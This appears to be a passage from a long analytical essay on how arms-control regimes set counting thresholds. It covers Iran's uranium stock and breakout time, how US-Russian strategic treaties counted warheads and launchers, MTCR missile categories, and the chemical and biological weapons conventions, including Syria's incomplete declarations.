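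The distinction is easy to lose in retelling. NDTV's *US Intelligence Refutes Israel, Says Iran 3 Years From Making Nukes* reported that Iran was "at least" three years from producing a weapon. Lillis and Cohen had written that it was "up to" three years from producing and delivering one. NDTV also quoted a senior American official who said Iran was "about as close as you can get before building" a weapon, which suggests that the bomb alone would take less than three years.

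Different thresholds don't explain the whole dispute, however. Israel claimed that Iran was racing towards a bomb, and US intelligence disagreed. Measuring Iran's uranium could not settle this, because they disagreed about its activities and decisions. According to Just Security's *Why War?*, Grossi had said in April that Iran's programme was "like a puzzle" whose pieces Iran had and might one day put together. Israeli officials thought it would do so soon, while the US agencies had seen no decision to begin.

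### The uranium after the strikes

An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found that the American bombing of three sites on 22 June had set Iran's nuclear programme back only "a few months", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). Later that summer, US analysts estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon.

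The effect of the strikes also depends on which threshold is used. Iran needs centrifuges to enrich uranium from 60% to 90%, so wrecking its enrichment plants lengthened its breakout time. But Iran still has the same number of significant quantities if its 60% stock survived, which was likely according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Nobody outside Iran has been able to check on its enriched uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in July 2025. It agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo that September but cancelled them in November, after European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions. In early February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The United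 States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. By June, the IAEA could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the stock, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

The second war seems to have barely changed the timeline. Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reported that after two months of fighting, American agencies still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon. In October, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

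In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In its report of 13 November, the agency repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors could not locate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels.

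Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran announced it on 12 June 2025 and the agency planned to visit the next day, but the Israeli attack began first. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

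Iran, Russia and China said on 18 November that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended. Two days later, CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* reported that Iran was moving nuclear infrastructure underground. Israel National News' *Israeli Assessment* of 24 November reported that Israeli defence officials nevertheless thought the threat was still developing and that they could wait several months before acting.

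### Warning time, false alarms and what the threshold misses

A material threshold gives the most warning when the stock of material is small. Under the 2015 limits, Iran would have needed about a year from the start of a breakout to produce its first significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium. By June 2025 it would have needed about a week. Nearly all the remaining warning time was the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and inspectors were not monitoring that work.

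Frequent inspections can make up for some of this. Murphy's *Checking Iran's enriched uranium stock is long overdue, IAEA report says* reports that the agency's guidelines call for a monthly check of highly enriched uranium. But based on the agency's conversion times, a state that removed its uranium hexafluoride the day after a check could finish metal parts one to three weeks later, before the next visit. A monthly check is therefore timely only if the state still has other work to do after making the parts. In practice, inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day before the war.

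Lowering the threshold would give earlier warning but cost more. Moore calculates that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would require the agency, which is chronically short of money, to carry out about twice as many inspections. The current values therefore partly reflect what member governments will pay for. If they are too high, a state could take enough material for a bomb while staying below the amount the agency's system is designed to detect.

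A threshold based on the amount of material can cause false alarms because the material has other uses. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home for its power programme, over a thousand significant quantities, and few governments think it is building a bomb. A rule that treated one significant quantity as a weapon would wrongly count Japan as having one. Iran's case is less clear. The IAEA notes that no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced highly enriched uranium, and Iran had also hidden nuclear work from inspectors. Even so, if the American assessment was right, Iran's stock had passed ten significant quantities without any decision to build a weapon. Other governments still had to judge Iran's intentions, although a threshold in kilograms was supposed to reduce the need for that.

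The threshold also does not count work that uses no nuclear material. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Whatever its scientists learned would shorten the later steps, but it adds nothing to the stock of nuclear material. A government that finished the design and the non-nuclear parts first, and enriched its uranium last, would look much less dangerous on this measure than it was. The restrictions in Section T covered such work, but Iran stopped letting inspectors verify them four years before the war.

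Without access, even the count of material becomes unreliable. The IAEA (2025) warns that the longer it goes without verifying the stock, the greater the risk that it cannot give assurance that the material remains in peaceful use. The 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for one day in June 2025, and it does not show whether the uranium is now buried under a collapsed tunnel or in a plant that inspectors have never visited.

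## Treaties that count missiles and launchers

Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium only while Iran let them into its plants. When the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, neither would let the other's inspectors onto its missile bases. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, researchers worked hard on ways to check compliance without entering the other side's territory. The two governments settled on reconnaissance satellites and chose what to limit largely based on what the satellites could detect.

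The treaties limited launchers and missiles and left warheads largely alone, because launchers are easier to see by satellite. A missile silo takes months to dig and can't be moved, and a missile submarine spends years in one of a few known shipyards. A nuclear warhead fits in the back of a lorry, and a satellite can't see it inside a missile or a bunker. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, by contrast, bans warheads but not missiles, partly because its aim was different. Latin American governments wanted no bombs at all, while the superpowers already had thousands and wanted to limit how many could reach the other side.

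### SALT I and the launcher

The SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers. Article I, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, barred both sides from starting to build fixed, land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. The agreement also capped missile submarines and their launch tubes. It didn't cover bombers, of which the United States had far more than the Soviet Union. Spare missiles in storage didn't count because they had no launchers.

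*1979 SALT II* (1979), the text of a later treaty that the US Senate never approved, sets the range threshold for an ICBM at 5,500 km, the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union.

Counting from space works only if the other side doesn't hide what is being counted. Article V, reprinted in Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, therefore banned deliberate concealment and interference with the other side's satellites. But neither side had to change its existing building practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so.

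Analysts could also misidentify what they saw in satellite images. After the freeze, American analysts spotted new Soviet silos that looked like missile launchers. The Soviet government said they were underground launch-control posts, and the US government eventually accepted this, although critics continued to list the silos as Soviet violations.

The bigger gap was in Article IV, reproduced in the National Academies volume, which allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. A new missile could carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and still use one launcher. Without breaking the agreement, the United States put its three-warhead Minuteman III into 550 silos, which then held 1,650 warheads instead of the 550 that single-warhead missiles would have carried. The Soviet Union later put missiles that could carry ten warheads into 308 silos, which the agreement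 also allowed.

Because SALT I fixed the number of launchers, putting more warheads on each missile was the obvious way to expand. The practice had begun before the treaty, when the first Minuteman IIIs entered service in 1970. Extra warheads also made each silo a more tempting target, because an attacker could use one or two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten.

Negotiators tried to close the gap in the next round of talks. *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) has a separate limit on missiles with multiple warheads, but the covering memorandum lists how to verify them as unresolved. A satellite photograph of a closed silo looks the same whether the missile inside has one warhead or ten. SALT II therefore counted every missile as having multiple warheads if its owner had tested any missile of that type with them.

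### START I and the attributed warhead

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two countries signed in July 1991, took this idea further. Article II, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. Each Minuteman III counted as three warheads and each Trident submarine missile as eight, regardless of how many it actually carried. The heaviest Soviet missiles counted as ten each, so the limit of 154 such missiles allowed 1,540 attributed warheads.

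Each side could check these numbers from outside by watching the other's flight tests. Radar and radio signals show how many re-entry vehicles (the heat-shielded casings that hold the warheads) a missile releases. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, START I banned testing a missile with more warheads than the treaty assigned to it. A government could still have secretly loaded extra warheads, but in wartime it would have had to rely on an arrangement it had never tested in flight.

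*Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department fact sheet, explains that launchers awaiting elimination counted as deployed even if they held no missile and, in many cases, could not fire one. Counting them overstated the American force, but it meant that nobody had to prove a silo was empty.

The counting rules were more lenient for bombers. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles generally counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. A bomber with only gravity bombs and short-range missiles counted as one. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled, so both governments considered them less useful for a surprise attack.

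### The INF Treaty and the warheads it spared

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole category of missiles, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes. It covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, so inspectors did not have to determine which type a missile carried. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

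The treaty's elimination protocol allowed the owner to remove and keep a missile's nuclear device and guidance equipment before crushing, burning or blowing up the rest. The United States later rebuilt warheads from its Pershing II missiles as aircraft bombs.

This loophole is less serious than it sounds, because the treaty's purpose was to remove missiles that could hit European cities and command posts within minutes, and a bomb in an American depot couldn't do that. A ban on the whole category was also easier to verify than a limit. A single missile of a banned type was evidence of a breach, whereas under a limit of 100, inspectors would have had to show that there were more than 100.

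INF also brought inspectors onto missile bases and into factories for the first time, and later treaties built on that access.

### New START and the warhead on the missile

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. A missile's warhead count was the number of re-entry vehicles actually on it. Each side declared this number for each missile. Inspectors could then choose a missile at a base and count the objects on its front end, which the hosts were allowed to cover.

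Each bomber counted as one warhead, which was a compromise. Neither country kept its bombers loaded in peacetime, so counting the weapons actually on board would have given zero.

Suppose a country has 100 land-based missiles of a type that a treaty counts as three warheads each, but has put only one warhead on each missile. It also has 200 submarine missiles that each count as eight warheads but carry four, and 40 bombers that can each carry 20 cruise missiles.

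| Part of the force | START I count | New START count | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 land-based missiles | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 200 submarine missiles | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 40 bombers | 400 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 2,300 | 940 | 2,700 |

Switching from one treaty's counting rules to the other's cuts this country's total by 59% without removing any weapons. *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, another State Department fact sheet, states that the new warhead limit was 74% below START's. The percentage is correct, but there is reason to be careful with it because the two limits count different things.

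New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* made a similar complaint at the time. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, so a country already at the bottom of that range had to remove only 150, or less than 9%, to comply with New START. With the discount for bombers, it might not have had to remove any.

The START I total is closer to what the force could carry after months of loading, while the New START total is closer to what its missiles could deliver today. A government worried about a sudden attack would care more about the New START total. But a country can put stored warheads back on its missiles much faster than it can build new ones, and New START did not limit warheads in storage. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads on each side, of which about 1,700 were deployed. The deployed figure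 is above New START's limit of 1,550, probably because the experts counted weapons at bomber bases individually.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits.

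According to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, said its limits had "placed the brakes" on any Russian build-up. She also said American intelligence could tell by itself whether Russia was breaking its promises. She is surely right about silos and submarines, but warheads are harder to check this way because New START's more accurate count depended on inspectors looking at the missiles. START I's cruder count would probably have been easier to verify without inspectors.

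The treaty's list of delivery systems was also out of date. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo, was outside the limits because it is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber. American officials cited Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal as reasons not to extend the treaty, and China refused to join talks on a replacement.

Nothing has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out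 no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

These treaties limited what two governments could own, while the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement about what governments export. The United States and six allies set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It aims to stop the spread of delivery systems for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

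MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) sets the main threshold. It places a complete rocket or drone in Category I, the strictest category, if it can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders chose 500 kg as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km as the distance that would matter in a war between close neighbours. Under the MTCR guidelines, members apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items, whatever the buyer wants them for, and do not authorise any exports of factories for making them.

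A rocket with a lighter load flies farther, so its range depends on its payload. In the 1980s Iraq cut the warhead weight of its Soviet Scud missiles and lengthened their fuel tanks, which roughly doubled their range from 300 km to more than 600 km. Under the annex, governments must therefore consider how a buyer could trade payload against range. The annex also defines range as the distance covered on the most favourable path, with full tanks and no wind, and uses the one-way distance for drones, even those that normally return.

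So far this is a system-level threshold, but the annex also puts major subsystems in Category I, including:

- individual rocket stages and re-entry vehicles
- rocket motors with a total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds, about the push of a five-tonne weight for 22 seconds
- guidance sets that can land half of the payloads within 10 km of a target 300 km away
- mechanisms for arming and firing a warhead

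Without these entries, a government could buy a missile one stage at a time and assemble it itself. The accuracy figure reflects the regime's purpose, since a missile that misses by 10 km is almost useless with ordinary explosives but could still devastate part of a large city with a nuclear warhead.

A system that contains a Category I item becomes Category I itself, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or copied. A small research rocket that could never carry 500 kg would therefore face the strictest controls if one of its stages came from a larger missile. Less sensitive parts, such as certain engines, propellants and ball bearings, fall into Category II, where governments have more discretion.

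### Space launchers

A rocket that puts satellites into orbit can usually carry more than 500 kg for more than 300 km. The MTCR describes the technology as "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile, although a missile's warhead must also survive re-entry. India, for example, used the first stage of its SLV-3 satellite launcher in Agni, a ballistic missile it first tested in 1989.

Under the guidelines, the regime is not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as they could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, this exemption covers almost no space programme with its own launcher. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on the Indian and Russian space agencies over a sale of rocket engines that burned liquid hydrogen. Such engines are poorly suited to missiles because the fuel boils away, so crews can't keep a missile ready to fire.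 But the regime categorises an engine by what it could lift, regardless of how practical it would be in a weapon.

### Drones and the American reinterpretation

Large drones cause the opposite problem, because many meet the Category I threshold but are of little use for nuclear attack. The MQ-9 Reaper carries well over 500 kg for more than 1,000 km, so it is in Category I. An F-16 fighter carries several times as much but is exempt, because the guidelines exclude manned aircraft. Software for converting a manned aircraft into a Category I drone is also in Category I.

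The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes U.S. attempts to loosen the rule. Starting in 2017, the United States proposed easier treatment for slower drones. It did not get the consensus needed to change the annex, so in 2020 it began treating selected drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II on its own authority. In September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighters. This cleared the way for a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9s, according to Reuters (2025).

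New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defended the 2020 change by arguing that many drones over the line do not pose the nuclear delivery threat the regime was meant to prevent. There was also a commercial motive. An American official said the 2025 policy would make the United States the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China", according to Kuramitsu's (2025) *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

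The main worry is that changing the controls on drones would set a precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that it could later justify relaxing the controls on cruise and ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, which armies also increasingly use. The comparison between drones and fighters has some merit, because a country that can buy an F-16 gains little extra nuclear reach from a Reaper, but the same argument would apply to many missiles. The 2020 speed limit was at least meant to separate drones from cruise missiles by a property that affects how hard they are to shoot down. Case-by-case review leaves more to the judgement of the government making the sale.

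The United States still uses some numerical thresholds. A Commerce Department rule of August 2026 eased exports of many smaller drones but kept missile-technology controls on any drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* (2026).

### Missiles built to fit the line

Sellers have also designed weapons around the limits. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg, just under both. India and Russia published a range of 290 km for their BrahMos cruise missile and developed longer-range versions after India joined the MTCR in 2016.

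These missiles are still less capable than what the makers could have sold, so the threshold did restrain the makers. The regime also helped to stop some programmes. Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s under American pressure and then joined. But North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles and missile technology to Iran and Pakistan. Export limits could make a missile programme slower and more expensive, but they could not stop a buyer with a willing supplier outside the regime.

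## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

The missile regime controls rocket stages and guidance sets as strictly as complete missiles but does not class them as missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, defines components as chemical weapons in their own right. An empty artillery shell and a barrel of liquid can each be a chemical weapon, even if they are stored a thousand kilometres apart.

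### "Together or separately"

Bombs and shells filled with poison, which most people picture as chemical weapons, are only a small part of what the convention bans, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors check that members comply with the convention.

Article II(1), in the text published by the OPCW, lists three kinds of chemical weapon, which count "together or separately":

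- toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that go into making them), unless they are meant for a permitted purpose
- munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals
- equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with those munitions

Without the words "together or separately" in the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of chemical weapons, an army could have avoided the ban by keeping its poison and its shells in different buildings. Armies often stored them separately for practical reasons. The United States kept more than half of its stockpile in bulk containers rather than in munitions.

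The second and third items depend on what an object was designed to do. A shell built to spread nerve agent counts even when empty, but the gun that fires it doesn't, because the gun also fires ordinary shells. The Treaty of Tlatelolco likewise leaves out the bomber, which has other uses, but it also leaves out a missile built only to carry nuclear warheads, as long as the warhead is detachable. The chemical convention has no such exception for single-purpose parts.

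The Chemical Weapons Convention covers weapons that no longer work. Shells made between 1925 and 1946 that have decayed too far to be used count as "old chemical weapons", which members must declare and destroy. The OPCW notes that members have not yet agreed on how to tell when a shell is unusable.

### Empty shells

The convention's annexes set out how members must declare and destroy their weapons and are as binding as the articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the rules, which divide weapons into three categories and set deadlines that run from the date the convention took effect.

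| Category | What it covers | Start destruction within | Finish within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons based on the most dangerous listed chemicals, and their parts | 2 years | 10 years |
| 2 | Weapons based on all other chemicals, and their parts | 1 year | 5 years |
| 3 | Unfilled munitions and devices, and specifically designed equipment | 1 year | 5 years |

For each type of empty munition, a government must declare how many it has, how much each one holds, and which chemical it was meant to hold. Inspectors then measure progress in destroying them by volume. Suppose a country has 10,000 empty shells that hold 3 litres each and 100 empty bombs that hold 200 litres each. The shells could hold 30,000 litres in total and the bombs 20,000. If the country destroyed all its shells and kept its bombs, it would have destroyed 99% of the items but only 60% of the capacity.

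The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore measures an empty shell by the amount of chemical agent it could hold, much as the START treaty counted a missile by the number of warheads it could carry.

The deadlines also required a country to finish destroying its empty shells five years before it had to finish destroying its nerve agent. At the five-year mark it could still legally hold 80% of its Category 1 weapons, some of which would be filled shells, but it would have had no empty shells left for the agent it kept in bulk.

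### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. This includes chlorine, rat poison and anaesthetics. A ban on every chemical that meets the definition would stop waterworks from disinfecting water with chlorine and hospitals from using anaesthetics.

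The exception for permitted purposes prevents this. A toxic chemical is not a weapon if its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and if its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. The permitted purposes are:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
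- military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

A city waterworks can store 50 tonnes of chlorine to treat water, but an infantry base with no water to treat would struggle to justify the same amount. A defence laboratory can keep a few grams of sarin to test its detectors, but it could hardly justify ten tonnes.

An item can also change status without anyone altering it. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but the same canister becomes a chemical weapon if soldiers use it as a method of warfare.

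Because the criterion doesn't rely on a list, it covers chemicals that the drafters had never heard of. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Novichok agents were not on the convention's lists until June 2020, but the agent was still a chemical weapon in 2018 because the attackers meant to poison someone with it.

### Schedules and declaration quantities

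Inspectors can't visit every building that contains a toxic chemical or know what a factory owner intends. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that set out what governments must report. India's government body for the treaty, the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, describes a fourth group for other chemical production facilities. The less use a chemical has outside weapons, the smaller the quantity a plant can make without a declaration.

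| Group | Uses outside weapons | Annual quantity above which a plant must be declared |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Few or none | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2 | Some, in modest amounts | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industry | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Very many | 30 or 200 tonnes, depending on the chemical |

Exceeding one of these thresholds doesn't make a chemical a weapon. Plastics companies make far more than 30 tonnes of phosgene, a choking agent used in the First World War. They have to report it and may have to let inspectors in, but they can keep making it. A gram of nerve agent made to kill is a weapon, even though it is far below the declaration quantity. Only Schedule 1 has a fixed limit on possession, which is one tonne per country.

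The ban covers a broad range of chemicals and applies according to their intended purpose. Exceeding the quantity thresholds only leads to declarations and possibly an inspection, so the drafters could set them low without harming industry. But quantities are still a proxy for danger, and they miss some dangerous chemicals. Chlorine, the first poison gas that armies used on a large scale, is on none of the schedules because so many people need it.

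Under the convention, an owner must destroy or convert a factory only if it is a chemical weapons production facility, meaning that it carries out the final stage of production or fills munitions. A plant that makes only earlier ingredients usually stays open under the industrial rules. A plant that can't avoid making a Schedule 1 chemical as a by-product is exempt if the chemical is no more than 3% of the output and inspectors can visit.

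### Binary munitions

A binary munition holds two chemicals in separate containers. Firing the munition mixes them, and they react to form the poison. The United States made binary artillery shells from 1987 to 1990, partly for safety, because each chemical alone is much less toxic than the nerve agent they produce. As a further precaution, the army stored one of the two containers apart from the rest of the shell.

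Binary shells are the best argument for counting parts separately. Their chemicals combine into poison only in flight, so if a munition had to contain poison to be a chemical weapon, a binary shell would be one for only a few seconds. A country could build 100,000 of them, let inspectors examine every one, and comply with the treaty until it fired them. American officials had the same worry in 1969 about Israel leaving the "last wire" of a nuclear bomb unconnected, but that bomb would have been unfinished, whereas a binary shell is stored in its finished form.

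The Chemical Weapons Convention defines "precursor" to include any "key component" of a binary system, meaning the chemical that most determines how toxic the final product is. A government must declare a key component as the amount of toxic product it would yield if all of it reacted, which no real shell achieves. The IAEA makes a similarly pessimistic assumption when it estimates how quickly a country could turn uranium into bomb parts.

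The less important chemical is harder to regulate, since it may be an ordinary industrial product. The annex bases the amount that must be destroyed on the weight of the key component. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon needs two tonnes of the key component for every tonne of the other chemical. A country that declares 100 tonnes of the key component would need 50 tonnes of the other chemical to go with it. If it has 80 tonnes, it must destroy the surplus 30 in the first two years of its destruction programme. After that, it must destroy one tonne of the other chemical for every two tonnes of the key component. The same chemical in a civilian factory does not count as a weapon, because it has a different purpose.

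### The Biological Weapons Convention

The chemical convention's test of type and quantity comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. Article I of the older treaty bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Each ban applies without the other, so a bomb designed to spread anthrax is illegal even if its owner has no anthrax.

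The first part is hard to apply because it allows "protective" purposes, and a laboratory that tests vaccines against a disease has to grow the germ that causes it. The second part has no such exception. In the late 1990s the Central Intelligence Agency had a contractor build and test copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how well the original worked. Some American officials thought the defensive aim made this lawful, while others thought the treaty banned the bomblet whatever the reason for building it. The wording favors the second group if the copies could have worked as weapons, although a copy built only for study is arguably not designed "for hostile purposes".

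The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. A limit in grams would mean little for bacteria, because a laboratory can grow a large amount from a tiny sample. Toxins don't multiply, and both treaties cover them. A laboratory that makes more than 100 grams of ricin a year, for instance, must declare this under the chemical convention, but the biological convention sets no threshold for ricin.

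The biological convention also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Governments then spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets.

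### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the chemical convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, that killed an estimated 1,400 people. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,000 tonnes of Category 1 chemicals, 290 tonnes of Category 2 chemicals and 1,230 unfilled munitions.

Most of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared were precursors. In 2014 an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, including some 580 tonnes of a sarin precursor and 20 tonnes of ready-to-use mustard agent. The chemicals were stored in bulk, and the munitions were empty. Although the deadliest chemical attack in decades had just taken place in Syria, the country would have had almost nothing to declare if the convention had covered only filled bombs and shells.

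Foreign governments and contractors destroyed all the declared chemicals removed from Syria, and inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But the inspectors never accepted that the declaration was complete. Since 2014 they have raised 26 issues with it, and 19 were still open in May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Those issues could involve large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

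Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors visit places that the old one had hidden. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and, separately, chemicals and related equipment. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. The new government amended Syria's declaration in June.

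| | Declared under Assad | Found or suspected by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 26 | More than 100 others suspected |
| Production facilities | 27 | 1 more |
| Munitions | About 1,230, unfilled | More than 70 bombs and rockets, by Syria's count |
| Chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes | Another chemical used to make nerve agents |

Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* attributes the count of more than 70 munitions to Syria's ambassador to the OPCW. Inspectors have confirmed only that there were dozens.

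In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that in August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, which fell into Category 3. They were the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under the inspectors' supervision since 2014.

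An American delegate told the Security Council that the 42 empty bombs awaiting destruction were similar to those used in Ghouta and in the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Anyone who held the bombs could have repeated either attack with a supply of sarin.

As late as November, inspectors identified equipment that had probably served to produce or use chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency. The ambassador, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he doesn't "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration". Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and Israeli air strikes hit some of the sites after he fell from power.

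### Proving purpose

Syria also shows how hard it can be to prove what a chemical is for. Its air force used chlorine as well as sarin, and a chlorine cylinder could have passed for water-treatment supplies until someone loaded it onto a helicopter. In January 2026 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people whom they identified.

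In 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare, among other things, any "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited". To declare such chlorine, Assad's government would have had to admit that it intended to use it for a prohibited purpose. Syria declared nothing within the 90 days.

Physical evidence can also disappear before anyone has established its purpose. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. According to the OPCW's February report, Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors saw pieces there that might have come from gas cylinders. The government opened an investigation.

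Defenders of the criterion can reply that inspectors can usually judge intent from evidence. They can compare the quantity with the claimed use, ask why an air base needs chlorine, look for munitions nearby, read the purchase records and interview the staff. The definition also helps inspectors because it treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, so a government with a suspicious stock has to explain it. The alternatives are worse, because a ban that relied on the schedules would not have covered Novichok agents until 2020 and would still not cover chlorine, while a ban on every toxic chemical would be impossible to obey.

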